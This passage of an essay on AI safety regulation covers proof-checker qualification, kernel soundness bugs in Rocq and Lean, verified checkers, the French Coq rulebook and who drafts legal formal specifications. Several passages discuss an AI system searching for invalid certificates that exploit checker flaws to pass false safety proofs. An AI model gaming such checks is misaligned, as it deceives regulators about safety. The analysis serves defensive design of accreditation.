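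ISO 26262 would be the strictest of these for a proof checker whose results nobody else examines. The Eclipse Foundation's tool qualification guidance pairs the standard's TCL3 rating with TQL-1, aviation's most demanding level. Aviation rules never require more than TQL-4 for a tool that can only miss errors, because they assume that other work will catch some of them. Under ISO 26262, the rating depends on whether that other work exists, which is a more useful test when a proof is the main evidence of safety.

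However, ISO 26262 leaves a loophole. A developer could run two unqualified checkers, argue that each would catch the other's mistakes, rate both at TD1 and so avoid qualifying either. According to Pothon's analysis, aviation rules would not allow this. An AI law could use ISO 26262's tool classification but require at least one checker to be qualified.

The bigger difficulty is that both industrial standards make the company that uses a tool responsible for qualifying it. Applied to AI, this rule would let developers approve the checkers used on their own systems, with outside reviewers looking at the paperwork. That may be tolerable for a car maker, which is still responsible for the rest of its safety evidence, but it would undermine a law meant to make developers prove to someone else that their systems are safe.

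All three schemes also cover tools that engineers use while developing a product, which IEC 61508 calls "off-line" support tools. The verifier that Ammann described instead works while the AI system is running and blocks unsafe actions. Such a checker would be part of the safety system itself, and the company would have to develop it to the full requirements for that system's SIL.

### What carries over, and what does not

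Approving a tool for a stated use would suit proof checkers well. The dam's operator, for instance, could not rely on an approval that covered only the flight guidance system's proofs. The approval should also specify the tool's settings. Bagnara warns that changing a single compiler option can lead an analysis tool to examine the wrong code, and a proof checker may have an option that allows unproved assumptions.

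Frozen versions are just as useful, because a regulator needs to know exactly which program accepted a proof. Rust Blog's *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (2026), drawing on interviews with engineers, reports that teams need software that stays stable over long product lifetimes. Some vendors are less strict about versions. Hitex promises that all future versions of TESSY, a testing tool with a T2 certificate from TÜV SÜD, will be qualified because its maker has established processes for changes and releases. That promise would be too weak for an AI proof checker, since a small change to the kernel could let false proofs through.

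Independent checking of output carries over most easily, because a second program can test the same certificate.

Confidence from use is the method that fits badly. EL-Sayed gives the usual calculation for software in service. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

$$P(\text{no failures in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

To be 95% confident that software fails less than once in a million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours of use without a failure, or 342 years on one machine. According to one estimate, this figure applies to safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and grows tenfold for SIL 2. The calculation assumes that future use will resemble past use.

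An AI system searching for proofs breaks that assumption. Suppose a flaw makes a checker accept one in a billion invalid certificates. If engineers submit a million invalid certificates by mistake, the chance that any gets through is about 0.1%. If an AI system generates a billion invalid candidates while searching for one that passes, the chance is 63%, and with ten billion it exceeds 99.99%. A system that learns from rejections could need far fewer attempts. If the safety claim is false, no valid proof exists, so any certificate that passes must exploit a flaw.

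The existing standards treat errors as either accidents or attacks, and an AI system that its developers merely reward for accepted proofs does not fit easily into either category. According to the scope statement for the third edition (IEC, 2026), the series sets no requirements of its own for malevolent action beyond the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards. The edition mentions AI but limits the related requirements to that analysis.

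A second weakness of a record of use is that it includes only the errors people notice. Hitex points out that later testing would probably not catch the mistake if TESSY wrongly reported that a set of tests had covered all the code. A false acceptance by a proof checker would be just as hard to notice. The dam would operate normally until the storm that the proof had supposedly shown it could withstand. Years without a reported error could mean that the checker is sound, or that nobody has looked at the proofs it accepted.

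Search also makes a second checker's value depend on whether any single certificate can fool both. No amount of searching will defeat the pair if no such certificate exists, but one flaw shared by both checkers may be enough to allow one.

None of this shows that an AI system would find a flaw in a particular checker. A kernel of a few hundred lines may not have one, though long use would be better evidence of that if the users had tried to break the kernel rather than trusted it. ISO 26262 ranks a tool's past use below validation for the parts of a car whose failure would be most dangerous. A regulator of AI proof checkers would have reason to go further and give no credit for ordinary use.

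## How far can a proof checker itself be shown to be correct?

Developers of proof checkers keep the trusted part small, encourage other people to write second checkers, and in a few cases prove the checker itself correct. These methods justify more trust than test suites and a record of ordinary use.

### Why a checker can be small

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the fact that a proof can be far easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and the prover can choose among ten rules at each step. The prover faces 10^40 possible sequences, but anyone given the right one has only 40 steps to check.

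The Metamath checker is 300 lines of Python that do little except substitute and compare. To apply the rule "from X, and X implies Y, conclude Y", for example, it replaces X with "inflow is above 900" and Y with "gate 2 is open", then tests whether the two resulting premises match lines already proved. If they do, it adds "gate 2 is open" to the proved lines. The program contains no logic of its own, because the rule about X and Y, like the laws of set theory, is stored in a data file as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. A programmer could read the checker in an afternoon but would still have to trust the axioms in the file.

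Lean and Rocq (named Coq until 2025) are proof assistants, programs in which people or AI systems write proofs. Their kernels have a rich logic built in and can also compute. For example, a kernel can verify that a large number is prime by running a short program instead of checking thousands of steps. This keeps proofs short, but it makes the kernels thousands of lines long and adds evaluators tuned for speed.

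The small-kernel design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. According to its preface, which Paulson (2012) quotes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, the programming language allows only the basic rules of inference to create an object of the type "theorem", so a faulty search procedure may fail to find a proof but cannot produce a false theorem. The LCF team also saw an advantage in not having to store proofs, which filled up the computer's memory.

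Isabelle, a descendant of LCF, does not normally keep full proofs. This is a drawback for a regulator, because a second checker needs a written proof to check. Makarius, one of Isabelle's main developers, has called on the Isabelle mailing list for a way to export full proofs and for an independently written checker. Lean and Rocq keep the whole proof, so a separate program can check it again. Rocq comes with such a program, coqchk. For Lean, Chris Bailey wrote an independent kernel called nanoda in a different programming language.

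### The record of kernel bugs

The most serious bugs in a proof checker let someone prove False, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so a proof accepted by a checker with such a bug doesn't guarantee that its result is true.

Rocq's developers publish a list of the critical bugs found since version 8.0, released in 2004. The list that accompanied version 8.20 in 2024, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, has 56 entries, or nearly three a year, and six were still open. An older estimate was one a year. The bugs vary in severity, and the developers think one was probably never exploitable. Some lasted a long time, including a mistake that entered the code in May 2006 and remained until January 2014.

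Nineteen of the 56 entries concern the parts of the kernel that run computations. In one of them, the fast evaluator translated names in a way that made True and False the same. Metamath avoids this kind of bug because its checker does not run computations, but its proofs are longer as a result.

The list gives mixed evidence for the value of separate re-checkers. One developer found a bug by running coqchk over a large mathematical library, and according to several entries, coqchk rejects the bad proof. According to others, coqchk had the same flaw, which is unsurprising because it shares code with the kernel.

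The developers also rate each bug's risk, mostly by how likely an honest user is to run into it. They call one bug "unprobable by chance" and rate another's risk as "none" because it requires a specially made file. These ratings suit mathematicians who want to avoid mistakes, but an accreditor of checkers for AI safety proofs would have to treat all these bugs as serious.

More flaws have appeared since. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, a vulnerability record from August 2026, describes how Rocq could report that a consistency check was on when the kernel was no longer applying it. This allowed a proof of False with no added axioms. The Linux distribution Fedora closed its own report of the flaw on 6 October after packaging version 9.3.0 (Vasilev, 2026, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*). VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker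 Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes another flaw, in which the kernel accepted certain definitions that loop for ever.

### What AI systems found in Lean

Several Lean bugs were found in the summer of 2026, some with the help of AI systems. According to Lean (2026), on 22 July the developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only hostile code running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug. It did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

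Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the refutation to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author.

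The false refutation had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. The proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two kernels. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that part. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Lean4Lean, a third checker, is less reassuring because it had the same bug as the official kernel. Its code for that part of the logic was a port of the official code.

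After these reports the developers looked harder at the kernel. The notes for Lean's 10 August release list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and two of the five also affected comparator. A well-run project should respond this way, but the bugs also suggest that the kernel had received less hostile scrutiny than its reputation implied.

In another case, the flaw lay outside the kernel, in a function that handles text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The security company found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. A month earlier, Anthropic's Claude had spent about eleven days on a full proof of the same theorem, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Anyone who knows the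 theorem's history would suspect a proof of a few lines, but a safety proof for a new AI system would have no history to compare it with.

### Isabelle and SMT solvers

Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, says so in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on the blog Machine Logic, and adds that a new one could turn up tomorrow. In an older mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, he wrote that he had never seen soundness bugs in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models spoil many. This fits the reservoir example, where the damage came from the assumption about storms. But his experience is with people who wanted their theorems to be true and would have noticed a suspiciously easy proof.

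SMT solvers, such as CVC4, have a worse record than kernels. They are far larger, and Tinelli noted in 2015 that people were still discovering bugs in mature ones. Since then, researchers have reported hundreds more in leading solvers through fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Many of these bugs only crash the solver, but some make it give a wrong answer. A proof assistant that accepts a solver's results without checking them is therefore less trustworthy than its own kernel. The remedy is to have the solver produce a proof that can be checked, as in the Kind 2 project, although Kind 2's documentation, *Proof Certificates*, shows that its proofs still contain steps marked "trust" by default.

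### Proving a checker correct

Someone who wants to prove a checker sound has to show that the program follows the rules of its logic, and that the rules themselves are consistent. If C is the checker and T is the logic, these claims are:

$$C \text{ accepts a proof of } A \;\Rightarrow\; T \vdash A \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \nvdash \text{False}$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove". Together the claims imply that C never accepts a proof of False.

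Proving the claim about the program is ordinary, though laborious, software verification. The claim about the logic is harder to prove because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a computer can check cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent logic can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would not be evidence that a logic is consistent. A developer can use a stronger logic to prove the original one consistent, but then needs a reason to trust the stronger one.

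John Harrison worked around this limit for the proof assistant HOL Light, whose logic is called HOL. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* he proved two nearby results:

$$I \vdash_{\text{HOL}} \mathrm{Con}(\text{HOL}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \vdash_{\text{HOL}} \mathrm{Con}(\text{HOL} - \{\infty\})$$

Con means "is consistent". The formula on the left says that HOL can be proved consistent if one adds I, a new axiom about very large sets. The formula on the right needs no new axiom but covers only a weaker HOL, without the axiom that infinite sets exist. Harrison argues that this weaker result is still useful because almost all past bugs in HOL programs came from mistakes in renaming variables. Those mistakes lead to a contradiction with or without infinite sets, so a proof about the weaker system would expose them. He concedes that a bug in HOL Light could have made it accept a false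 proof of its own correctness.

Later projects went further, with different gaps.

| Project | What it proves | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's self-verification | The rules of HOL, and code close to the real kernel, never yield False | An extra axiom, or a weaker logic; the match with the program that actually runs |
| Candle, a verified version of HOL Light | The machine code of the whole prover produces only true theorems | A strong enough set theory, a model of the processor, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the proof |
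| MetaCoq, a model of Rocq written in Rocq | A checker for the core of Rocq's logic follows the written rules | That computations in the logic always finish; the kernel's fast evaluators |
| Lean4Lean, a Lean checker written in Lean | Parts of the checker follow the rules of Lean's logic | The proof is incomplete, and the part ported from the official kernel contained a serious bug |

MetaCoq assumes that computations in Rocq's logic always finish. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the assumption either.

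The theorem leaves less doubt than it may seem to. Mathematicians have studied these logics for decades, and the bugs people find are nearly always in programs. De Moura made the same point about the Collatz case, where the error was in the code rather than the theory. Candle therefore seems the best model for an accredited checker, because its correctness proof extends to the machine code. But Candle uses HOL, a simpler logic than Rocq's or Lean's, and an accreditor who chose it would be asking AI developers to work in a language that fewer of them use.

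### What a sound kernel does not protect against

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and those assumptions can contradict each other. Suppose one hydrologist working on the dam proof assumes that inflow never exceeds 900 cubic metres a second, and another assumes that it reached 950 in a past flood. A prover can derive False from these two assumptions, and from False it can derive anything, including that the dam will never overflow. The kernel would be right to accept the proof. The error could be hard to spot because an automated prover can use a contradiction without reporting it.

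The usual way to show that a proof's assumptions are consistent is to give one case in which they all hold. ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), a rulebook by the French cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria, gives the example of a system of access permits. The assumptions say that two permits can merge into one, and that the merged permit allows exactly what either allowed before. The rulebook treats permits as whole numbers, each allowing any action with an equal or lower number, and merging as taking the larger. This case need not resemble the real product, because it only has to prove that the assumptions can all be true at once.

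Unfinished proofs are easier to catch. Proof assistants let people mark a step as "to be done" and carry on. The forum post *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* mentions AI-written proofs that contained such placeholders and passed unless someone filtered them out. It recommends automatic tests that reject any proof with a placeholder or an axiom outside an approved list.

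Notation can mislead even a careful reader. A developer could define a symbol so that the screen shows "h < H" when the kernel has checked "h < 10 × H". Rocq can also insert conversions without displaying them, for instance by treating the number 0 as "false" and every other number as "true". The kernel checks only the underlying formula, not the notation a regulator reads.

The software around the kernel is another weak point. According to ANSSI's rulebook, Rocq loads compiled library files without checking their contents, so someone could tamper with a file after the kernel has checked it. Plugins, extensions written in an ordinary programming language, can make the kernel accept invalid proofs. coqchk guards against both because it rechecks every file and loads no plugins. *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me, 2026) reported a memory flaw in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled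 Lean programs rely on. The flaw affected every version up to April 2026, and no proof about a program written in Lean would have revealed it.

Finally, anyone who relies on the checker has to trust the processor that runs it. Tinelli includes this in his list of what people take for granted about verification tools. Running the check again on a different make of processor takes little effort and would catch most processor faults.

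### The French rules for using Coq

The rulebook from ANSSI and Inria is the closest thing to an official standard for accepting machine-checked proofs. It applies to the French scheme for the Common Criteria, an international standard under which evaluators examine a product's security before a public body certifies it. The seven assurance levels range from "functionally tested" to "formally verified design and tested", according to an ANSSI slide deck. The aim was to clarify what the agency expects of developers and evaluators, according to the abstract of *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020). Coq began at Inria, so people close to the tool helped write the rules for trusting it, as in aviation.

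The document has 27 rules for developers and seven for evaluators. Evaluators must:

- check that the version of Coq has no known critical bug, or that the proof avoids the affected features;
- run coqchk on the compiled files and everything they depend on, and confirm that it covered the main theorems;
- review any outside library that the certification body does not already know, including the code of its plugins;
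- list the unproved statements on which the key theorems depend;
- make sure that the main theorems are not about a type of object that might have no members;
- display hidden conversions when they read the model.

If coqchk finds an inconsistency, the evaluators must fail the affected part of the evaluation.

The rule about types deals with theorems that are true only because nothing fits their definitions. The rulebook gives a faulty definition of a tree that requires every tree to contain two smaller trees. No such tree can exist, because the smaller trees would never end, so any statement about "all trees" is true.

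Developers may not switch off any of three named kernel checks, use either of two settings that weaken the logic, leave proofs unfinished or use experimental features. They may add logical axioms only from one part of Coq's standard library, and must list the ones they use. They may make other assumptions about the product's surroundings if they show that those assumptions can all be true at once.

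Some of these rules have proved useful. The universe-checking flaw in the August 2026 record arises only if a developer switches off one of the three checks, a step the rulebook had banned since 2020. The rules would have helped less with the looping definitions, which they don't forbid.

ANSSI says its development rules are meant to make "inadvertent inconsistencies" less likely, so they chiefly address honest mistakes. The rulebook also does little to test the kernel. Evaluators consult a list of critical bugs kept by Coq's developers, which ANSSI describes as partial, and re-check proofs with coqchk, a tool from the same developers. An AI safety law would need stronger safeguards against deliberate inconsistencies and more rigorous testing of the kernel.

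Part of the French system already resembles accreditation. The certification body keeps records of outside libraries that developers may use, sometimes with restrictions. If evaluators review a whole library, later evaluations can rely on the result, but if they review only the parts that one product uses, the next evaluators may have to start again.

### What an accreditor could require

An accreditor could reasonably begin by requiring developers to publish the kernel's source code, a written statement of its logic and a full history of its bugs. Trail of Bits could find the flaw in Lean because Lean's code is public. Publication also helps attackers, but a developer's AI system would probably have access to the checker anyway, since it needs one to test its proofs.

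The accreditor could also require at least two checkers that share no code. Checkers with different names may still have code in common. Lean4Lean had copied part of the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page describes a checker that its developer adapted from nanoda. That checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs in a public test suite and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. These are good results, but the tests include only tricks that someone has thought of. A regulator might have to pay for independent checkers, since a public requirement should not depend on one programmer's willingness to maintain nanoda.

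The Collatz case complicates the earlier argument for freezing versions, because a frozen checker keeps its bugs. A regulator can combine frozen versions with prompt fixes if developers must submit their full certificates and the regulator keeps them. After each fix, the regulator could run the new version on every stored certificate to see which fail.

Each certificate should come with a list of the axioms it uses, which the regulator could compare with an approved list. The list should come from the separate checkers, because the proof assistant's own report can omit unsafe steps. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a case in which Rocq reported no unusual assumptions for a proof that relied on an unsafe step, while the separate checker coqchk rejected the same file.

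A bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw, would supply the hostile testing that ordinary use does not. HOL Zero, a small proof assistant, set a precedent with its reward for soundness flaws, which Kubota mentions on the Isabelle mailing list. Claims would be easy to judge, because a certificate that proves False with only the approved axioms wins if an accredited checker accepts it. The accreditor should also fund its own search for such flaws, using the strongest AI systems available, before it approves a checker and after every change to the kernel. The reward would have to be large, because a developer without a valid proof for its system could gain a great deal from keeping a flaw secret.

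## Who would write a legally binding formal specification?

An accredited checker still needs a specification to check against. For the reservoir, somebody has to decide that the yearly chance of overtopping may not exceed 1 in 10,000, and somebody has to turn that limit into a formula. Setting the limit is a political choice about risk and writing the formula is technical drafting, but the two are hard to separate because whoever writes the formula also decides whether a flood in the town downstream counts.

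### Five possible authors

A legislature has the clearest right to decide how much risk the public should bear. Legislatures already write numbers into law, such as drink-driving limits and tax rates, and could debate a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 in the same way. But few legislators could check that the formula expresses what they voted for, and correcting a statute can take years.

An expert agency can hire hydrologists and logicians. In the United States it must usually publish a proposed rule, answer significant comments and defend the rule in court if it is challenged. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But the Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "reasonable". If an agency turned such a word into a formula, the formula would be most likely to survive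 in court if the statute clearly authorised the agency to write it.

A standards body brings together engineers from many countries and can revise its text without waiting for a parliament. But most participants come from organisations that can afford to send them, and often from the companies that will have to comply.

The developer could write the specification, since it knows its own system best. Drug companies already propose the quality specifications for their products, which the FDA accepts or rejects. The same arrangement for AI would avoid forcing one specification on very different systems, but the regulator would have to notice what the developer had left out. The dam's operator, for example, might overlook the danger to the town or choose to leave it out.

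Finally, citizens could set the level of risk, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose members were mostly picked at random, spent five weekends on abortion law before the 2018 referendum. It recommended what the law should allow, and the government and parliament then drafted the legislation. A similar assembly could weigh flood risk against the cost of a larger spillway without writing any formal logic.

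These authors can share the work. The best precedent is a United Nations regulation on self-driving cars, which governments, trade associations and a public research centre produced without a citizens' process.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes a car on a motorway without input from the driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what such a system must do before a national authority may approve a type of car that has one. The system's main duty, written in ordinary words, is to be free of "unreasonable risks" and not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

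For a few situations the regulation replaces these words with mathematics. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

TTC is the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, v_rel. The regulation measures it when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v_rel²/12 metres to lose its closing speed, and dividing by v_rel gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds presumably allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 40 km/h, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, so the specification includes assumptions about the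 world.

In other cases the authority must decide whether a careful human could have prevented the collision, and an annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance. If a simulated driver avoids the collision by braking, the collision counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too.

The first simulated driver ignores another car until that car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Any braking is hard, at about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity.

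The second driver predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger. For a gap of d metres, when a collision is not yet imminent, its braking is

$$b = 4\ \text{m/s}^2 \times \frac{d_{safe} - (d-2)}{d_{safe} - d_{unsafe}}$$

up to a limit of 4 m/s². The regulation calculates d_safe and d_unsafe from the two cars' speeds, a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and assumed braking strengths. At 60 and 40 km/h they come to about 40 and 27 metres.

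The two driver models can give very different results. Suppose the slower car is 36 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts sideways at 25 centimetres a second, which could easily be ordinary wandering. With cars of normal size, the second model detects a possible collision and brakes at nearly 2 m/s². The first calculates a time to collision of over 6 seconds and does nothing. If the other car straightens up two seconds later, the first model never brakes. The annex does not specify which model should prevail when they differ.

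### Who drafted it and how it became binding

The drafting papers archived in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* show that industry was involved early. In January 2019 CLEPA and OICA, which represent parts suppliers and vehicle makers, submitted text for several of the definitions, while Germany circulated consolidated drafts. The archive also lists a later proposal to add criteria based on a driver model, and a July 2021 paper in which the two trade bodies raised "concerns" about a proposed performance model. The background to the annex's first simulated driver comes from JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association, and the second driver came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Keeping both looks like a compromise.

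The regulation became binding through a 1958 treaty. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which government delegates vote, adopts a text, which comes into force about six months after the UN notifies the parties unless enough of them object. No parliament has to vote on a figure such as 0.375 metres. According to the United Nations treaty record, the draft went out on 22 July 2020, and the regulation came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals.

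The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. In September 2020, before that text came into force, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), most experts who spoke were fairly supportive, but the Swiss expert opposed the proposed speed. Both changes came into force in January 2023. The annex's charts of which collisions the system must avoid still only covered speeds up to 60 km/h, so authorities had to run the models themselves for higher speeds.

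### How careful is the careful driver?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both simulated drivers on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving. In each case another car had cut in and the human driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event from video, removed the human's braking and let a simulated driver take over. In simulations with no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

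| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Background documented by Japan's car makers' association | European Commission's Joint Research Centre |
| What triggers a reaction | The other car's distance from the centre of its lane, then a time to collision under 2 seconds | A predicted crossing of paths and a gap that is too short |
| Braking compared with the humans | Later in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, by a median of 0.5 seconds overall | Earlier in 28 of 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds overall |
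| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Olleja and colleagues trace the first model's crashes to its fixed delay. The model brakes 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its normal zone, however suddenly that car swerves. At a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the other car moves another 0.6 metres in that time, but at 1.8 m/s it moves about 2 metres, which puts most of it in the wrong lane. A human notices the urgency and reacts faster.

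Legally, a crash that the first model fails to avoid counts as unpreventable, so an automated car that also crashes there could still pass. The second model has the opposite fault and might require a system to avoid crashes that no careful human could prevent.

The sample is small and covers only cut-ins. The drivers look faultless partly because the researchers chose near-crashes, but this matters little, as only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. The drivers were younger than average, so they were probably no more careful than most. The study is therefore good evidence that the first model is slower than ordinary attentive drivers, at least in sudden cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues add that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the model's numbers.

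The World Forum took a different approach on 24 June 2026, when it adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Japan's delegate explained that the drafts relied less on strict tests and pass/fail criteria than on safety management and monitoring in service, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that they avoid a single bright-line measure. The benchmark is still a competent and careful human driver, but the rules now describe it mostly in words.

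When the regulators moved from motorway lanes to all kinds of driving, they relied less on formulas. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection that formal guarantees suit only closed domains.

### Traffic rules and tax rules as formulas

Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a more ambitious formalisation in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

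$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f. Similar rules cover lane changes and right of way. The engineers proved that there would be no collisions of the kinds the model covers if every road user followed the rules.

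The proof depends on the numbers chosen for these quantities. Take two cars at 100 km/h, with ρ at half a second, a at 3 m/s² and b_f at 8 m/s². If the law assumes the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, the safe distance is 73 metres. If it assumes at least 6 m/s², the distance falls to 37 metres. A car can provably obey RSS under either assumption. A driver on a crowded motorway would probably find a 73-metre gap absurd.

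IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, builds on this work. An engineer from Intel, which then owned Mobileye, chaired its working group. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not set their values. That leaves a regulator to choose how much risk to accept, which seems the right division of labour. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares RSS with the regulation's models and the centre's own.

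Some law is already close to a formula. Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues developed at Inria, is designed for statutes that describe a calculation. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together and place each piece of code beside the paragraph it translates. The language represents a general rule and its exceptions the way lawyers do. For example, American tax law lets a home seller exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from income, or often $500,000 for a married couple. A Catala program states the first figure as the default and the second as an exception. If two exceptions of equal rank apply, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one.

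Merigoux and his colleagues translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala and found a bug in the official implementation. They also proved that the main steps of the Catala compiler preserve the program's meaning. Catala seems the best model for the drafting process, since a lawyer can see which words produced which line of code. The code does not replace the statute, so if a court reads a paragraph differently, the programmers have to change the code. The developers limit their claims for Catala to areas where the law leaves little room for interpretation. A family's benefit depends on incomes and children's ages, which are easy to record, whereas an AI specification might depend on whether someone has suffered harm.

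### When a private body writes the law

Laws often adopt technical standards that private bodies own and sell. If a formal specification were such a standard, people might have to pay to read the law that protects them. A citizen who wanted to challenge the specification would also need the file in a form that a checker can run.

European courts have moved towards open access. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU Court of Justice, which had held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, overruled the Commission on 5 March 2024 because it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. It did not decide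 whether copyright can protect such standards.

American courts have reached a similar result on different grounds. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that once a town enacts a privately written building code, copyright no longer protects the code as law. In 2023 another appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that federal rules incorporate, because such non-commercial copying is fair use. Neither decision requires a standards body to publish its standards. An AI law could avoid these disputes by adopting only specifications that anyone may download, run and copy. The UN regulation comes close, because its text is free and the Joint Research Centre has published the code for the second driver.

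The other legal problem is how far a legislature may delegate its power. The US Supreme Court has long distrusted laws that let private companies regulate their competitors, and in 1936 it struck down one that let coal producers set binding wages and hours. In 2025 it upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme that relies on a private administrator, because the federal agency kept the final say. When a federal agency adopts a private standard, it must adopt a specific edition, so later versions have no legal force until the agency adopts them too. In Europe, a 1958 ruling called *Meroni* allows EU institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion.

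These limits matter more for formal specifications than for ordinary standards. A specification in Lean or Rocq would normally use definitions from a shared mathematical library. If the library's maintainers changed its definition of probability, for instance, they could change what the law required without touching the specification. An agency would have to adopt fixed versions of the specification and everything it imports. It would also have to understand the text well enough to make its own decision. Even a process with expert participants can be captured. One US cryptographic standard included a random-number generator that many experts believe the National Security Agency had weakened.

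### The European standards for AI

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, in broad terms. For example, accuracy must be "appropriate" and the remaining risk "acceptable". Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements and, for some systems, convince a notified body, a private assessor designated by a government.

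In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft standard for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the bodies then aimed to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. The delay helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the high-risk requirements. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

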